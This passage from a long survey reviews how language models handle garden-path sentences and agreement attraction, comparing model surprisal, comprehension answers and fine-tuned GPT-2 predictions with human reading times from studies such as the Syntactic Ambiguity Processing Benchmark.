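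| Pronoun that can't be an object | When the girl attacked they remained calm | The verb or the missing comma is responsible, not a misread noun |
| Passive verb | When the girl was attacked the lamb remained calm | The local string "attacked the lamb" is responsible |

The verb control works best as a 2×2 design. The researcher measures the effect of removing the comma in sentences with "attacked", then subtracts the effect of removing it in sentences with "slept". The remaining effect requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, which is when the object reading should arise.

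None of these controls separates commitment from weighted competition, because both predict a smaller spike when the object reading is impossible. Stronger models may also rely on local strings. In Ding's measurements of the next sentence, the passive version had a median of 12% of the garden-path sentence's effect, but 45% for Llama 3.1 70B and over 50% for two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters.

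### Asking what the sentence meant

Comprehension questions test the interpretation a model reaches after the whole sentence. In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) followed "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" with the question "Did the man hunt the deer?" The control sentence was "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which reverses the clauses.

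In some sentences, they also replaced the deer with a child, an unlikely object for the verb. In others, they used verbs such as "wash", which don't need an object. "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" means that the boy washed himself while the dog barked loudly.

Ten people responded to each of 456 sentence-question pairs, and each person saw only one test sentence. The words appeared one at a time, so nobody could look back. People were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?" On questions about the possible misreading, they averaged 37.0% across the garden-path sentences and their controls.

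The prompt contained the whole sentence and four solved examples without garden paths. Amouyal and colleagues used eight versions of the prompt and averaged the probability of the correct answer. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78% across all conditions. Each cell in the table gives the percentage score on garden-path sentences, followed by the score on the reordered controls.

| Model | Likely object | Unlikely object | Verbs like "wash" |
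|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9 / 16 | 62 / 83 | 22 / 83 |
| GPT-4o | 17 / 12 | 79 / 83 | 38 / 71 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, chat version | 23 / 33 | 81 / 92 | 51 / 87 |
| o1-preview | 68 / 44 | 89 / 92 | 92 / 99 |

The first column is hard to interpret as evidence of misparsing. GPT-4 scored only 16% on sentences with no garden path, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer to whether the man hunted the deer is "not necessarily", but they offered only "yes" and "no" as options and counted "no" as correct. A reader who parses the sentence perfectly could still guess "yes".

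The "wash" items are much better evidence, because "no" really is the right answer. GPT-4 scored 61 points lower on the garden-path versions than on the controls. People also showed their clearest garden-path effect on these items. The effect in people narrowly missed statistical significance with likely objects.

A paraphrasing task avoids much of the problem of plausible guesses. The models had to split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all scored above 90% on the controls, even with likely objects, and every model did worse on the garden-path versions. A model's probability of answering the question correctly only moderately predicted whether its paraphrase was correct (average AUC of 0.70).

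### GPT-5 and the seven structures

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, extended the question method to 31 models and seven structures. Four were garden paths: the three described above and a type like "The complex houses married soldiers", in which "houses" turns out to be a verb. The other three were difficult for different reasons:

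- "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" has one clause nested inside another.
- "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" contains several negations.
- "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain" has two similar nouns that are easy to mix up.

The abstract reports that GPT-5 scored 93.7% on these three structures but only 46.8% on garden paths. Both scores are at low reasoning effort, because OpenAI's models don't let users turn reasoning off. The results look very different at high effort.

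| GPT-5 accuracy in percent | Garden path, low effort | Control, low effort | Garden path, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrase or zero complement | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| Noun phrase or sentential complement | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| "The complex houses married soldiers" | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| Reduced relative | 65 | 98 | 94 |

The high-effort scores average about 88%, compared with 93% on the other three structures, so extra reasoning removed most of the gap. The high-effort scores come from one prompt per question instead of eight, but increases of 29 to 55 points are too large to dismiss for that reason. More reasoning didn't help every model, and it often made the smallest ones worse.

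Even at low effort, much of GPT-5's difficulty was unrelated to garden paths, since it averaged 64.5% on the unambiguous controls, only about 18 points above its garden-path score. Some of its errors are debatable. For example, after the control "The policeman saw that the lights were off", the question "Did the policeman see the lights?" had "no" as its correct answer. The clearest evidence of misparsing comes from the last two rows, where GPT-5 scored 33 to 35 points higher on the controls than on the garden-path sentences.

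A tendency to answer "yes" could also lower the garden-path scores, because the answer counted as correct was "no" for all four types. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) reports such a tendency. This tendency can't fully explain GPT-5's garden-path scores, because GPT-5 scored 100% on the questions about similar nouns, where the example answer was also "no".

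Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that garden paths are special because a reader has to discard a wrong interpretation, while the other structures mostly strain working memory. The low control scores make this less compelling. They also propose that models show the human pattern only when they are neither too weak nor too strong. This doesn't fit GPT-5 on the zero-complement sentences at low effort, where it scored similarly low on the garden paths (32%) and the controls (27%).

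GPT-5 is no longer a recent model, and the study included no closed models from other companies. Ding's October 2026 study is newer, but it covers only open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The 46.8% figure is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest current systems can do, especially when they use reasoning.

### Recovery after the disambiguating word

Some researchers also measure how long the difficulty lasts. In *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, Baitalik and Datta (2026) compared two kinds of model on 100 garden-path sentences, each paired with a control. Causal models predict each word from the words before it, while masked models fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides.

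For the masked models, Baitalik and Datta hid each word in turn and measured how improbable it was given the rest of the sentence. This pseudo-surprisal isn't on the same scale as ordinary surprisal, so the safest comparisons are between a garden-path sentence and its control within one model. The table shows the average difference at the disambiguating word for the zero-complement sentences.

| Model | Type | Garden-path effect |
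|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium | Causal | 6.50 |
| GPT-2 | Causal | 5.86 |
| RoBERTa-base | Masked | 4.33 |
| BERT-base | Masked | 3.33 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | Masked | −0.15 |

Across all three constructions, the causal models averaged 3.09 and the masked models 1.32. A masked model already has "calm" in its input when it scores "remained", which probably softens the conflict, so a smaller effect doesn't mean that it handles the ambiguity better. The masked models also differ from one another by more than the two groups differ on average, and the causal group contains only two versions of GPT-2. Baitalik and Datta had to exclude two other causal models, both from the Pythia family, because their scores contained suspicious repeated values.

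The recovery measure is the sum of the extra surprisal over a fixed stretch of the sentence. Across all constructions, it was 4.79 for GPT-2 and 4.87 for GPT-2-medium. Despite the name "recovery", a higher total means more lasting difficulty. If the stretch includes the disambiguating word, as the paper's algorithm indicates, only about 1.7 of the extra surprisal came from later words.

A model's first reading can persist after surprisal returns to normal. Ding followed garden-path sentences with an unrelated fragment such as "While the nurse washed the baby" and measured whether models treated "the baby" as the object of "washed". Garden-path sentences raised this tendency about three quarters as much as sentences in which the noun really was an object. The effect was positive in all 22 models tested on the main set of sentences.

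### Why surprisal and later answers can differ

Surprisal at "ran" measures a prediction made before the sentence was complete. An answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" comes later and can draw on everything in the text. In a causal transformer, "ran" and the words after it can't change the activations for "the deer", but their own activations can still encode the correct structure. A model could therefore show a large spike in surprisal and answer correctly, or rely on the outdated activations for "the deer" and answer incorrectly.

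An answer also depends on processes that have no effect at the disambiguating word. A model can infer from general knowledge that the man hunted the deer, as GPT-4's errors on the reordered sentences suggest. It can also reason at length before answering, as GPT-5 did at high effort. A better control for the question is to add a comma to the original sentence, which removes the ambiguity but keeps the word order and leaves the guess just as plausible. Ding found that models wrongly answered yes much more often without the comma, so the garden path does cause some of the errors.

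These wrong answers did not predict how strongly the first reading still influenced the next sentence. In ten models that passed the control questions, the correlation between the two measures across sentences ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain this, because Ding found split-half reliabilities between 0.77 and 0.98 for the two measures.

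## Why model surprisal underpredicts human reading difficulty

People slow down at the disambiguating word of a garden-path sentence far more than a language model's surprisal predicts. The prediction relies on surprisal theory, the linking hypothesis that the time a reader spends on a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. Either the theory is wrong about people, or language models' word probabilities differ from human readers' expectations.

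### Surprisal theory and Levy's identity

*A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (Hale, 2001) proposed measuring the mental load at a word by the total probability of the sentence structures ruled out so far. For example, the invented model in the previous section that kept both readings of "When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm" gave "remained" a probability of 1/512, so "remained" ruled out continuations with a total probability of 511/512. *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension* (Levy, 2007) described the load as the work of reallocating mental resources when beliefs about a sentence change, and showed that this gives the same formula.

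The proof is short. Let H be a complete hypothesis about a sentence, which includes its structure and all its words, even those the reader hasn't reached. P(H) is its probability given the words so far. When the next word *w* appears, every hypothesis with a different word in that position drops to zero. The others keep their relative sizes, and dividing each by P(*w*) makes them add up to 1 again:

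P(H | *w*) = P(H) / P(*w*)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new beliefs are from the old ones:

D = Σ P(H | *w*) × log₂ [P(H | *w*) / P(H)]

For every surviving hypothesis, the ratio in square brackets is 1/P(*w*). The eliminated hypotheses have no weight, and the weights of the survivors add up to 1. Therefore:

D = log₂ [1 / P(*w*)] = −log₂ P(*w*)

This is the surprisal of *w*.

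The identity holds only if the hypotheses include the words. In the invented example, the hypothesis "subject reading, with 'remained' as the next word" rises from 1/512 to 1, which gives all 9 bits. If the hypotheses are bare structures, such as "the lamb is the subject", each usually allows many next words, so *w* makes a structure more or less likely rather than just keeping or eliminating it. The divergence is then only the part of the surprisal due to a change of reading, which was 4 of the 9 bits in the example.

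The size of the update therefore depends only on the word's probability, regardless of how a reader or a model represents the sentence. This lets researchers test the theory with language models that have no explicit grammar. The theory also requires that halving a word's probability add the same number of milliseconds in every kind of sentence.

### Evidence from ordinary text

To test the theory, researchers need to know how probable a reader finds each word. Psychologists traditionally asked people to guess the next word and counted the answers, but this method can't measure small probabilities. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, point out that a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0099 should matter as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.99. A few hundred guesses would detect only the second rise. Language models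 assign a probability to every word, so their surprisal has become the usual substitute for human expectations.

Model surprisal predicts reading times well on ordinary text. Timkey and colleagues cite studies that found a robust correlation between the two, including one that covered 11 languages. *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty* (van Schijndel and Linzen, 2021) cites an earlier estimate that each extra bit of surprisal adds about 4 ms to self-paced reading times.

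Ordinary text is a weak test of surprisal because most of its sentences are simple and people also take longer to read long or rare words. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation*, Huang, Arehalli and colleagues (2024) compared reading-time predictions made with and without surprisal on ordinary sentences. Word length, frequency and position explained the differences between words almost as well without surprisal as with it.

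Better language models also don't necessarily predict reading times better. Among the weaker models of the 2010s, those that predicted text more accurately also fit reading times better, but the trend has since reversed. Huang and colleagues and Yoshida and colleagues both cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which larger models fit worse, and Yoshida and colleagues place the best fit at around the size of GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). A plausible reason is that large models are trained on far more text than any person could read, so rare names and facts are more predictable to them than to readers.

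### The Syntactic Ambiguity Processing Benchmark

Huang and colleagues built this benchmark to test surprisal theory on difficult sentences. In a self-paced reading experiment, 2,000 English speakers each read 40 ordinary sentences and 52 test sentences in about 25 minutes. Each participant read only four test sentences in each of 13 conditions, so that they would not get used to a construction. Between 220 and 440 people read each test item, enough to measure the effect for individual sentences.

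The benchmark includes 24 sets of sentences for each of the three types of garden path from the previous section. Within a set, all three types share the disambiguating word and the next two words. The other constructions are relative clauses with different subjects, relative clauses that could describe either of two nouns, and errors in subject-verb agreement.

Huang and colleagues measured surprisal with GPT-2 small and with an LSTM trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia. They then fitted a regression to the reading times for the ordinary sentences. Readers often move on before they have fully dealt with a word, so its difficulty spills over to the next few words. The regression therefore included the surprisal of the current word (S₀) and of the three words before it (S₁, S₂ and S₃). For GPT-2, it gave the following reading time in milliseconds:

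reading time = 1.12 S₀ + 1.12 S₁ + 0.58 S₂ + 0.24 S₃ + other terms

The other terms account for each word's position, length and frequency, and for differences between readers and between sentences.

Finally, Huang and colleagues used these coefficients to predict reading times for the test sentences. If surprisal explains the difficulty of both kinds of sentence, the same coefficients should predict reading times for both. The table gives the extra reading time at the first word after the critical one, where most effects were largest.

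| Construction | Example | Observed slowdown | Observed divided by predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb or reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 202 ms | 31 |
| Noun phrase or zero complement | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 150 ms | – |
| Noun phrase or sentential complement | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 64 ms | 10 |
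| Agreement error | Whenever the nurse calls, the doctors stops working immediately | 57 ms | 7 |
| Relative clause about the more distant noun | Janet charmed the executive of the assistants who decides almost everything | 27 ms | 5 |
| Relative clause about the nearer noun | Janet charmed the executives of the assistant who decides almost everything | Not reliable | – |
| Object relative clause | The bus driver that the kids followed | Not reliable | – |

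The models usually predicted a slowdown in the right place, but the predicted slowdown was much too small. For reduced relatives, the LSTM predicted a slowdown of 6.6 ms and GPT-2 predicted 7.1 ms, compared with 202 ms in people. Both models also predicted similar slowdowns for the three types of garden-path sentence, whereas people found reduced relatives hardest and sentential complements easiest.

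Surprisal did little better at explaining which sentences within a construction were hardest, accounting for at most about half of the explainable variation. Noise is not a good explanation for this shortfall, because two random halves of the participants largely agreed on which garden-path sentences were hardest (reliability above 0.8 for all three types).

### How large is the shortfall?

In a simplified calculation by Timkey and colleagues, GPT-2's surprisal over the disambiguating word and the next two words is about 4 bits higher in the reduced relatives than in the control sentences. At roughly 2 ms per bit, this predicts a slowdown of about 8 ms. People took more than 300 ms longer to read the same three words, nearly 40 times the prediction.

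Yoshida and colleagues instead say that surprisal predicts about 1/10 to 1/30 of the slowdown. The two summaries differ because the larger figure sums over three words, covers only the hardest construction and rounds the conversion factor. GPT-2's coefficients for the current word and the two before it add up to 2.8 ms per bit. If all 4 bits fall on the disambiguating word, the predicted slowdown is about 11 ms, which is about 27 times too small.

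The original result is the best one to quote. People slowed down 5 to 31 times as much as predicted at the first word after the critical one, depending on the construction. These figures also depend on the analysis. When Huang and colleagues used the logarithm of reading times, which reduces the influence of very slow responses, the range was 3 to 27 times. When Yoshida and colleagues analyzed the same data with different exclusions and a different regression, unmodified GPT-2 small predicted 7% of the slowdown for reduced relatives, 19% for sentential complements and 15% for zero complements, so people slowed down about 14, 5 and 7 times as much as predicted.

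Reasonable adjustments to the probabilities seem unlikely to close the gap. At 2 ms per bit, a 300 ms slowdown requires 150 extra bits of surprisal, so "remained" would have to be about 10⁴⁵ times less probable in the garden-path sentence than in its control.

A larger conversion factor would not solve the problem either. Van Schijndel and Linzen had already found the same shortfall with smaller groups of readers and noted that its size differed between constructions. A factor large enough for the sentential complements would still be too small for the reduced relatives. They also checked whether their networks could not assign very low probabilities, and found no support for that explanation. A network trained on soap opera dialogue, which has much simpler sentences than Wikipedia, made similar predictions.

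### Giving syntax its own weight

Unexpected structure might matter more to people than to language models, because a reader has to work out what a sentence means while a model only has to predict words. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) tested this by training LSTMs to predict both words and supertags, which are labels for how a word combines with its neighbors. "Gathered" has different supertags in "The squirrels gathered near the tree" and "The squirrels gathered a few acorns", because it takes an object only in the second.

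Their measure of syntactic surprisal compares the likely tags of a new word with what the model expected before it appeared:

syntactic surprisal = −log Σ P(tag | words including the new one) × P(tag | words before it)

A rare noun in a position where any noun would fit has high ordinary surprisal but low syntactic surprisal. Arehalli and colleagues included both measures in the regression, so each could have its own effect on reading time, in milliseconds per bit.

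Compared with ordinary surprisal alone, the combination raised the predicted garden-path effects by about 2 to 4 ms at the disambiguating word and about 1 ms at the next word. The predictions were still an order of magnitude too small. Zhou and colleagues point out that the measure considers only the new word's tag, which may explain part of the shortfall. In "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", the reader also has to reanalyze "fed".

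### Keeping fewer parses

Surprisal might also be too low in garden-path sentences because models can consider more readings at once than people can. Timkey and colleagues tested this with the recurrent neural network grammars described in the previous section. The grammars showed larger garden-path effects when forced to keep only the wrong reading, but the slowdowns predicted from every version's surprisal were still far smaller than people's on all three constructions.

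The forced version is the most informative because it sets an upper limit on how much losing the correct parse can raise surprisal. Even when the correct parse was removed and every parse left made "remained" ungrammatical, the surprisal of "remained" was too low to account for human reading difficulty, so better choices about which parses to discard could not close the gap.

Timkey and colleagues also found that the models' predictions for ordinary sentences improved as the number of parses increased, leveling off at around 25. The largest garden-path effects came from models with 2 to 10 parses. If people had a fixed limit on parses, the same number should give the best results for both kinds of sentence.

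These results led Timkey and colleagues to favor reanalysis as an explanation, a separate process in which readers notice that their interpretation has failed and build a new one. They cite a 2025 eye-tracking study in which surprisal could account for the garden-path effect when readers did not look back, but greatly underpredicted how often they looked back. An average slowdown may therefore combine a small delay from surprise with a much longer delay from reanalysis on some trials.

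The agreement errors in the benchmark also fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues based them on the zero-complement sentences, with the same verbs. Errors such as "The doctors stops" are wrong under any reading, yet they slowed people by only 57 ms, compared with 150 ms for the zero-complement garden paths. People may have treated the errors as typos, whereas a garden-path sentence has a correct reading to find.

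The evidence for reanalysis remains indirect. As Arehalli and colleagues acknowledge, it is often unclear how large a slowdown existing theories of reanalysis predict, so those theories haven't been put to the test that surprisal theory failed by predicting too small a slowdown.

### Measuring the change in syntactic beliefs

Zhou and colleagues, including Hale, propose measuring reanalysis as a change in beliefs about structure alone. Their parser assigns probabilities to possible syntactic trees before and after each word. The trees contain no words, so Levy's identity does not apply, and the size of the change can differ from surprisal.

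They measure the change with the Rényi divergence:

D_α(p‖q) = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ p(tree) × [p(tree) / q(tree)]^(α − 1)

Here q is the distribution before the word and p is the distribution after it. α is positive, and as it approaches 1 the formula becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to trees whose probability has risen sharply. Suppose two trees have probabilities of 15/16 and 1/16 before a word, and 1/2 each after it. The divergence is about 1.0 bit when α is close to 1 and 2.1 bits when α is 2. It approaches 3 bits as α grows, because the second tree has become 8 times as probable and log₂ 8 = 3.

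The parser needs the sentence's length in advance to compare beliefs over the same set of trees, so Zhou and colleagues replaced the unread words with blanks. The benchmark's participants had similar information because dashes on the screen marked the words still to come.

Zhou and colleagues first fitted a regression directly to the garden-path sentences and their controls. Every measure still underestimated the slowdowns, and only the syntactic belief update ranked the three constructions in the right order of difficulty. Surprisal predicted about the same difficulty for reduced relatives, the hardest type, as for sentential complements, the easiest. With higher values of α, the predicted slowdowns were closer in size to those of human readers and correlated more strongly with them.

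The second regression is the fairer test of a general theory because it used only ordinary sentences. The predicted slowdowns were smaller and the correlations weaker than in the first, but the belief update still gave the right order and larger effects than surprisal or syntactic surprisal. The Kullback–Leibler version of the belief update is never larger than the surprisal from the same model, but it can predict a longer slowdown because the regression estimates its milliseconds per bit separately.

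The new measure did not explain why some sentences were harder than others of the same type, and syntactic surprisal generally did better at this. The new measure's success also depends on the choice of grammar. In preliminary tests, it often failed to produce the human pattern when the syntactic trees were drawn in another common way.

Some of the remaining shortfall may come from parser errors. In another preliminary test, Zhou and colleagues pushed the parser towards the correct structure once it had seen the disambiguating word. They no longer underestimated the slowdown for reduced relatives or sentential complements when they used the Kullback–Leibler version and fitted the regression directly to the garden-path data. This result is promising for the theory, but it doesn't test whether a rule learned from ordinary reading carries over to garden paths.

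### Training a model on reading times

Yoshida and colleagues asked whether any language model could match human reading times through surprisal. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2 on the benchmark's garden-path sentences to bring the reading times calculated from the models' surprisal closer to human ones. At each training step, a regression on words outside the disambiguating region set how many milliseconds of reading time corresponded to each bit of surprisal.

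An early version inflated the predicted reading times at the disambiguating word by lowering surprisal elsewhere in the sentences, which raised the number of milliseconds the regression assigned to each bit of surprisal. Yoshida and colleagues prevented this by penalizing changes in the regression's coefficients.

They repeated the training 23 times, each time holding out one sentence pair from each construction. The training and test sentences shared no ambiguous verbs and no words in the disambiguating region. The table shows how much of the human slowdown GPT-2 small predicted on the held-out pairs, again at the first word after the disambiguating word.

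| Construction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Main verb or reduced relative | 7% | 73% |
| Noun phrase or sentential complement | 19% | 83% |
| Noun phrase or zero complement | 15% | 73% |

After training, the model also ranked the constructions in the same order as people, and all three sizes of GPT-2 became better at predicting reading times for three collections of ordinary text. GPT-2 small's accuracy on BLiMP, the set of grammatical minimal pairs, fell only from 82% to 80%. But its perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average surprisal in bits, rose from 53 to 80 on one collection of stories, so it had become noticeably worse at predicting text.

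Training GPT-2 small only on reduced relatives also increased the slowdown it predicted for the other constructions, from 9.6 to 51.5 ms for sentential complements and from 18.1 to 48.9 ms for zero complements. Yoshida and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned something general about garden paths. But after training, its predictions were nearly the same for both constructions, while people find zero complements much harder than sentential complements. The model may have learned a general penalty for an unexpected main verb without learning what makes one garden path harder than another.

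As a control, Yoshida and colleagues tried the same training on "The reporter that the senator attacked" and "The reporter that attacked the senator". People read "attacked" more slowly in the first, which many researchers attribute to memory because "the reporter" is farther from the verb. The best model captured only 22% of this effect, and the training usually worsened predictions for ordinary text.

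This suggests that there are reading patterns the method can't reproduce. The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because only the garden-path regression included the surprisal of earlier words, which gave the models more ways to fit the data.

### What a match or mismatch can show

The next-word probabilities of a fine-tuned model can reproduce most of the garden-path slowdown while also fitting ordinary reading times. This weakens a common argument against surprisal theory. Researchers had inferred from the repeated failure of existing models that surprisal could not explain garden-path effects.

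That doesn't mean that people's expectations have those values, because the models learned the probabilities from the reading times that the theory is supposed to explain. Yoshida and colleagues recognize that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute in practice if researchers can train a model in any way they like. They suggest restricting the training, for example to natural text in the amounts people encounter, or requiring evidence that the brain represents the competing parses and their probabilities. The first restriction would exclude the fine-tuned models. It seems reasonable, since the case for using language models in these tests was that they learn from word frequencies, as people are supposed to do.

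A match in reading times is also weak evidence that a model processes sentences the way people do, just as GPT-2 and Pythia reach similar surprisals in different ways. GPT-2 processes each word in a single pass through its layers and, even after fine-tuning, cannot go back to reread as people often do. If people slow down partly because they are repairing a misreading, a fine-tuned GPT-2 that predicts the slowdown does so through a different process.

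Surprisal is still a good measure of a model's own expectations when it doesn't match human reading times. GPT-2's 4-bit effect correctly describes its predictions whether people need an extra 8 ms or 300 ms, because the number of milliseconds per bit depends on the readers. GPT-2's larger garden-path effects after the extra training also correctly measure its expectations, which the training has changed.

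## Agreement attraction as a test of how models find the subject

A language model's agreement errors can give clues about how it finds a verb's subject. Researchers provoke such errors with sentences like "The key to the cabinets were rusty", in which the plural "cabinets", called the attractor, interferes with agreement between "key" and the verb.

### The human pattern

When people in experiments complete a phrase like "The key to the cabinets", they wrongly use a plural verb about 13% of the time. With "The keys to the cabinet", they wrongly use a singular verb only about 3% of the time. *Agreement attraction in comprehension* (Wagers, Lau and Phillips, 2009) cites these averages from earlier work and examines how people read such errors. The table shows its results for sentences with singular subjects. The reading times are for the word after the verb, where the effects were clearest.

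| Type of sentence | Reading time | Judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet was rusty | 314 ms | 93% |
| The key to the cabinets was rusty | 321 ms | 91% |
| The key to the cabinet were rusty | 416 ms | 25% |
| The key to the cabinets were rusty | 358 ms | 55% |

The plural attractor made the ungrammatical sentences easier to read and more than doubled their acceptance rate, but had no reliable effect on the grammatical ones.

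Wagers and colleagues found the same effect in object relative clauses, such as "The drivers who the runner wave to each morning". The subject of "wave", "runner", comes right before it, and the attractor, "drivers", is farther away. The wrong verb slowed readers by 62 ms when the first noun was "driver" but by only 10 ms when it was "drivers". Readers therefore can't simply be matching the verb to the nearest noun. The researchers found no attraction when the subject of the relative clause was plural.

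### Searching memory for a subject

One explanation is that "cabinets" corrupts the reader's record of the subject before the verb appears, so that "the key to the cabinets" sometimes counts as plural. If so, "cabinets" should make "was" harder to read by about as much as it makes "were" easier. Wagers and colleagues found no such difficulty with "was" and argued for cue-based retrieval instead.

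In cue-based retrieval, a reader stores earlier phrases in memory as sets of features, and the verb provides cues for retrieving the subject. The cues from "were" are "subject" and "plural". In "The key to the cabinet were", "key" matches the first cue and "cabinet" matches neither. In "The key to the cabinets were", each noun matches one cue, so the reader sometimes retrieves "cabinets" and misses the error. With "was", "key" matches every cue, so the reader almost always retrieves it. If only plurals carry a number feature, "was" provides no number cue, which would explain why singular attractors have little effect.

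Attention, the operation by which a transformer draws on earlier words, looks similar. Each attention head, one of many units that do this in parallel, computes a query vector *q* for the current word and a key vector *k* for every available word. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight on word *i* is:

weight(*i*) = exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ)

The head then adds up a third set of vectors, the values, in proportion to these weights. *Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) treats queries as retrieval cues, keys as the index and values as the stored content. For example, if the head scored only two words, giving "key" 2 because it is a subject and "cabinet" 0, "key" would get 88% of the weight. If the plural "cabinets" scored 1.5, the share for "key" would fall to 62%.

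Ryu and Lewis (2021), in *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models*, used this parallel to explain attraction. In GPT-2, an ungrammatical verb had lower surprisal when an attractor matched it in number, and attention patterns in specialized heads were consistent with interference between similar nouns.

However, the verb starts the search in cue-based retrieval, whereas GPT-2 calculates the probability of "were" from the words before it. Attention from "were" back to the nouns can affect only the predictions for later words. If a faulty search lowers the surprisal of "were", an earlier word must have started it, before anything marked the verb as plural. The specialized heads may also matter less than their attention patterns suggest. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced four of these heads to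 attend only to the wrong noun, and GPT-2 still usually favored continuations that fit the true subject.

### Eleven models and two constructions

Most earlier studies of transformers used one model and tested only conditions in which people show attraction. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026) tested eleven models from the GPT, Bloom, XGLM and Gemma 3 families, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. None were trained as chatbots. For each construction, they tested all eight combinations of three properties: whether the subject was singular or plural, whether the verb agreed with it, and whether the other noun matched it in number.

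The 192 sentences with prepositional phrases were like "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed". All eleven models showed attraction in the condition where people do. When the attractor ("posters" in this example) was plural, the surprisal of the wrong verb fell by an average of 2.4 bits, which made that verb about five times more probable.

Nine of the models also showed attraction with plural subjects, in sentences like "The slogans on the poster unsurprisingly was designed", though the average effect was only about 0.4 bits. This may be consistent with human behavior. Wagers and colleagues used only singular subjects in their experiments with prepositional phrases, and von der Malsburg and Padó cite two studies of speech production that found attraction with plural subjects.

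Attractors had no reliable average effect in grammatical sentences, as in people, but this match is almost automatic because surprisal is logarithmic. With a singular subject, the correct verb, "was", had a surprisal of about 5.5 bits. A plural attractor lowered the surprisal of "were" from 12.7 to 10.4 bits, which is a large change in bits but a tiny change in probability. Even if all the probability that "were" gained had come from "was", the surprisal of "was" would have risen by only about 0.04 bits. So the lack of an effect in grammatical sentences is evidence against a corrupted record of the subject in people, but not in models.

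### Disagreement on relative clauses

The other 384 sentences contained relative clauses, such as "The marines who the officer want to promote". Eight models showed the usual human effect, but the three XGLM models did not. Ten of the eleven found "want" less surprising in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than in "The marines who the officers want to promote". Cue-based theories predict the opposite, that a mismatched noun makes a correct verb harder if it has any effect. In some comparisons, different models showed effects in opposite directions, and no model reproduced the whole human pattern.

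The models largely agreed on which verbs were surprising, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.95, but not on the much smaller differences that an attraction experiment measures.

Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers don't explain how people process agreement. Their measure is right for predicting reading times but less suitable for finding out how a model identifies the subject, because changing "marine" to "marines" may make both singular and plural verbs more or less likely. Comparing the correct and incorrect verb forms after the same words removes this effect. The table shows how strongly the models preferred the correct form on average, based on the study's regression results.

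| Construction | Subject | Other noun matches subject | Other noun differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | Singular | 7.2 bits | 5.0 bits |
| Prepositional phrase | Plural | 5.6 bits | 5.3 bits |
| Relative clause | Singular | 3.7 bits | 2.6 bits |
| Relative clause | Plural | 7.3 bits | 7.6 bits |

By this measure, the models' average behavior looks much more human. A mismatched noun weakens the preference mainly when the subject is singular, in both constructions. With plural subjects in relative clauses, the small increase is not statistically significant. The puzzling result for "The marine who the officers want" seems to arise largely because both verb forms become less surprising, which confusion about number can't explain. These averages may hide large differences between models.

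A different choice of constructions or models could easily have changed the conclusion. Testing only prepositional phrases would have shown human-like attraction in every model, and testing relative clauses only with XGLM would have shown none. Relative clauses can also distinguish a failed search for the subject from a simple preference for agreement with the nearest noun, because the nearest noun is the subject. In the prepositional phrases the nearest noun is the attractor, so attraction errors could come from either. Von der Malsburg and Padó describe relative clauses as untested in transformers, although Ryu and Lewis had already included them in their work on GPT-2.

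### Why might relative clauses be different?

One possible explanation is that the verbs in the relative clauses were harder to predict. The sentences with prepositional phrases used "was" and "were", while the relative clauses used verbs such as "want". The correct verbs had an average surprisal of 5.5 bits with prepositional phrases and 11.2 bits with relative clauses, so the models' estimates may have been less reliable for the relative clauses. Von der Malsburg and Padó doubt this explanation because larger models should then do better, yet the two Gemma models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, departed most from the human pattern. But Gemma also differs from the GPT models in its design and training data, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out. A better test would use the same verbs in both constructions, for example by putting "was promoting" and "were promoting" in the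 relative clauses.

Multilingual training is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. The GPT models, trained mainly on English, came closer to human behavior on relative clauses than the multilingual Gemma models did. But the study included only three GPT models, and they were no closer than Gemma on prepositional phrases.

Transformers also have direct access to every earlier word in a sentence, while human memory is limited. This might explain why the models behave differently from people in more complex constructions. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same models show strong attraction with prepositional phrases, and the relative clauses are short, with only three words between the attractor and the verb.

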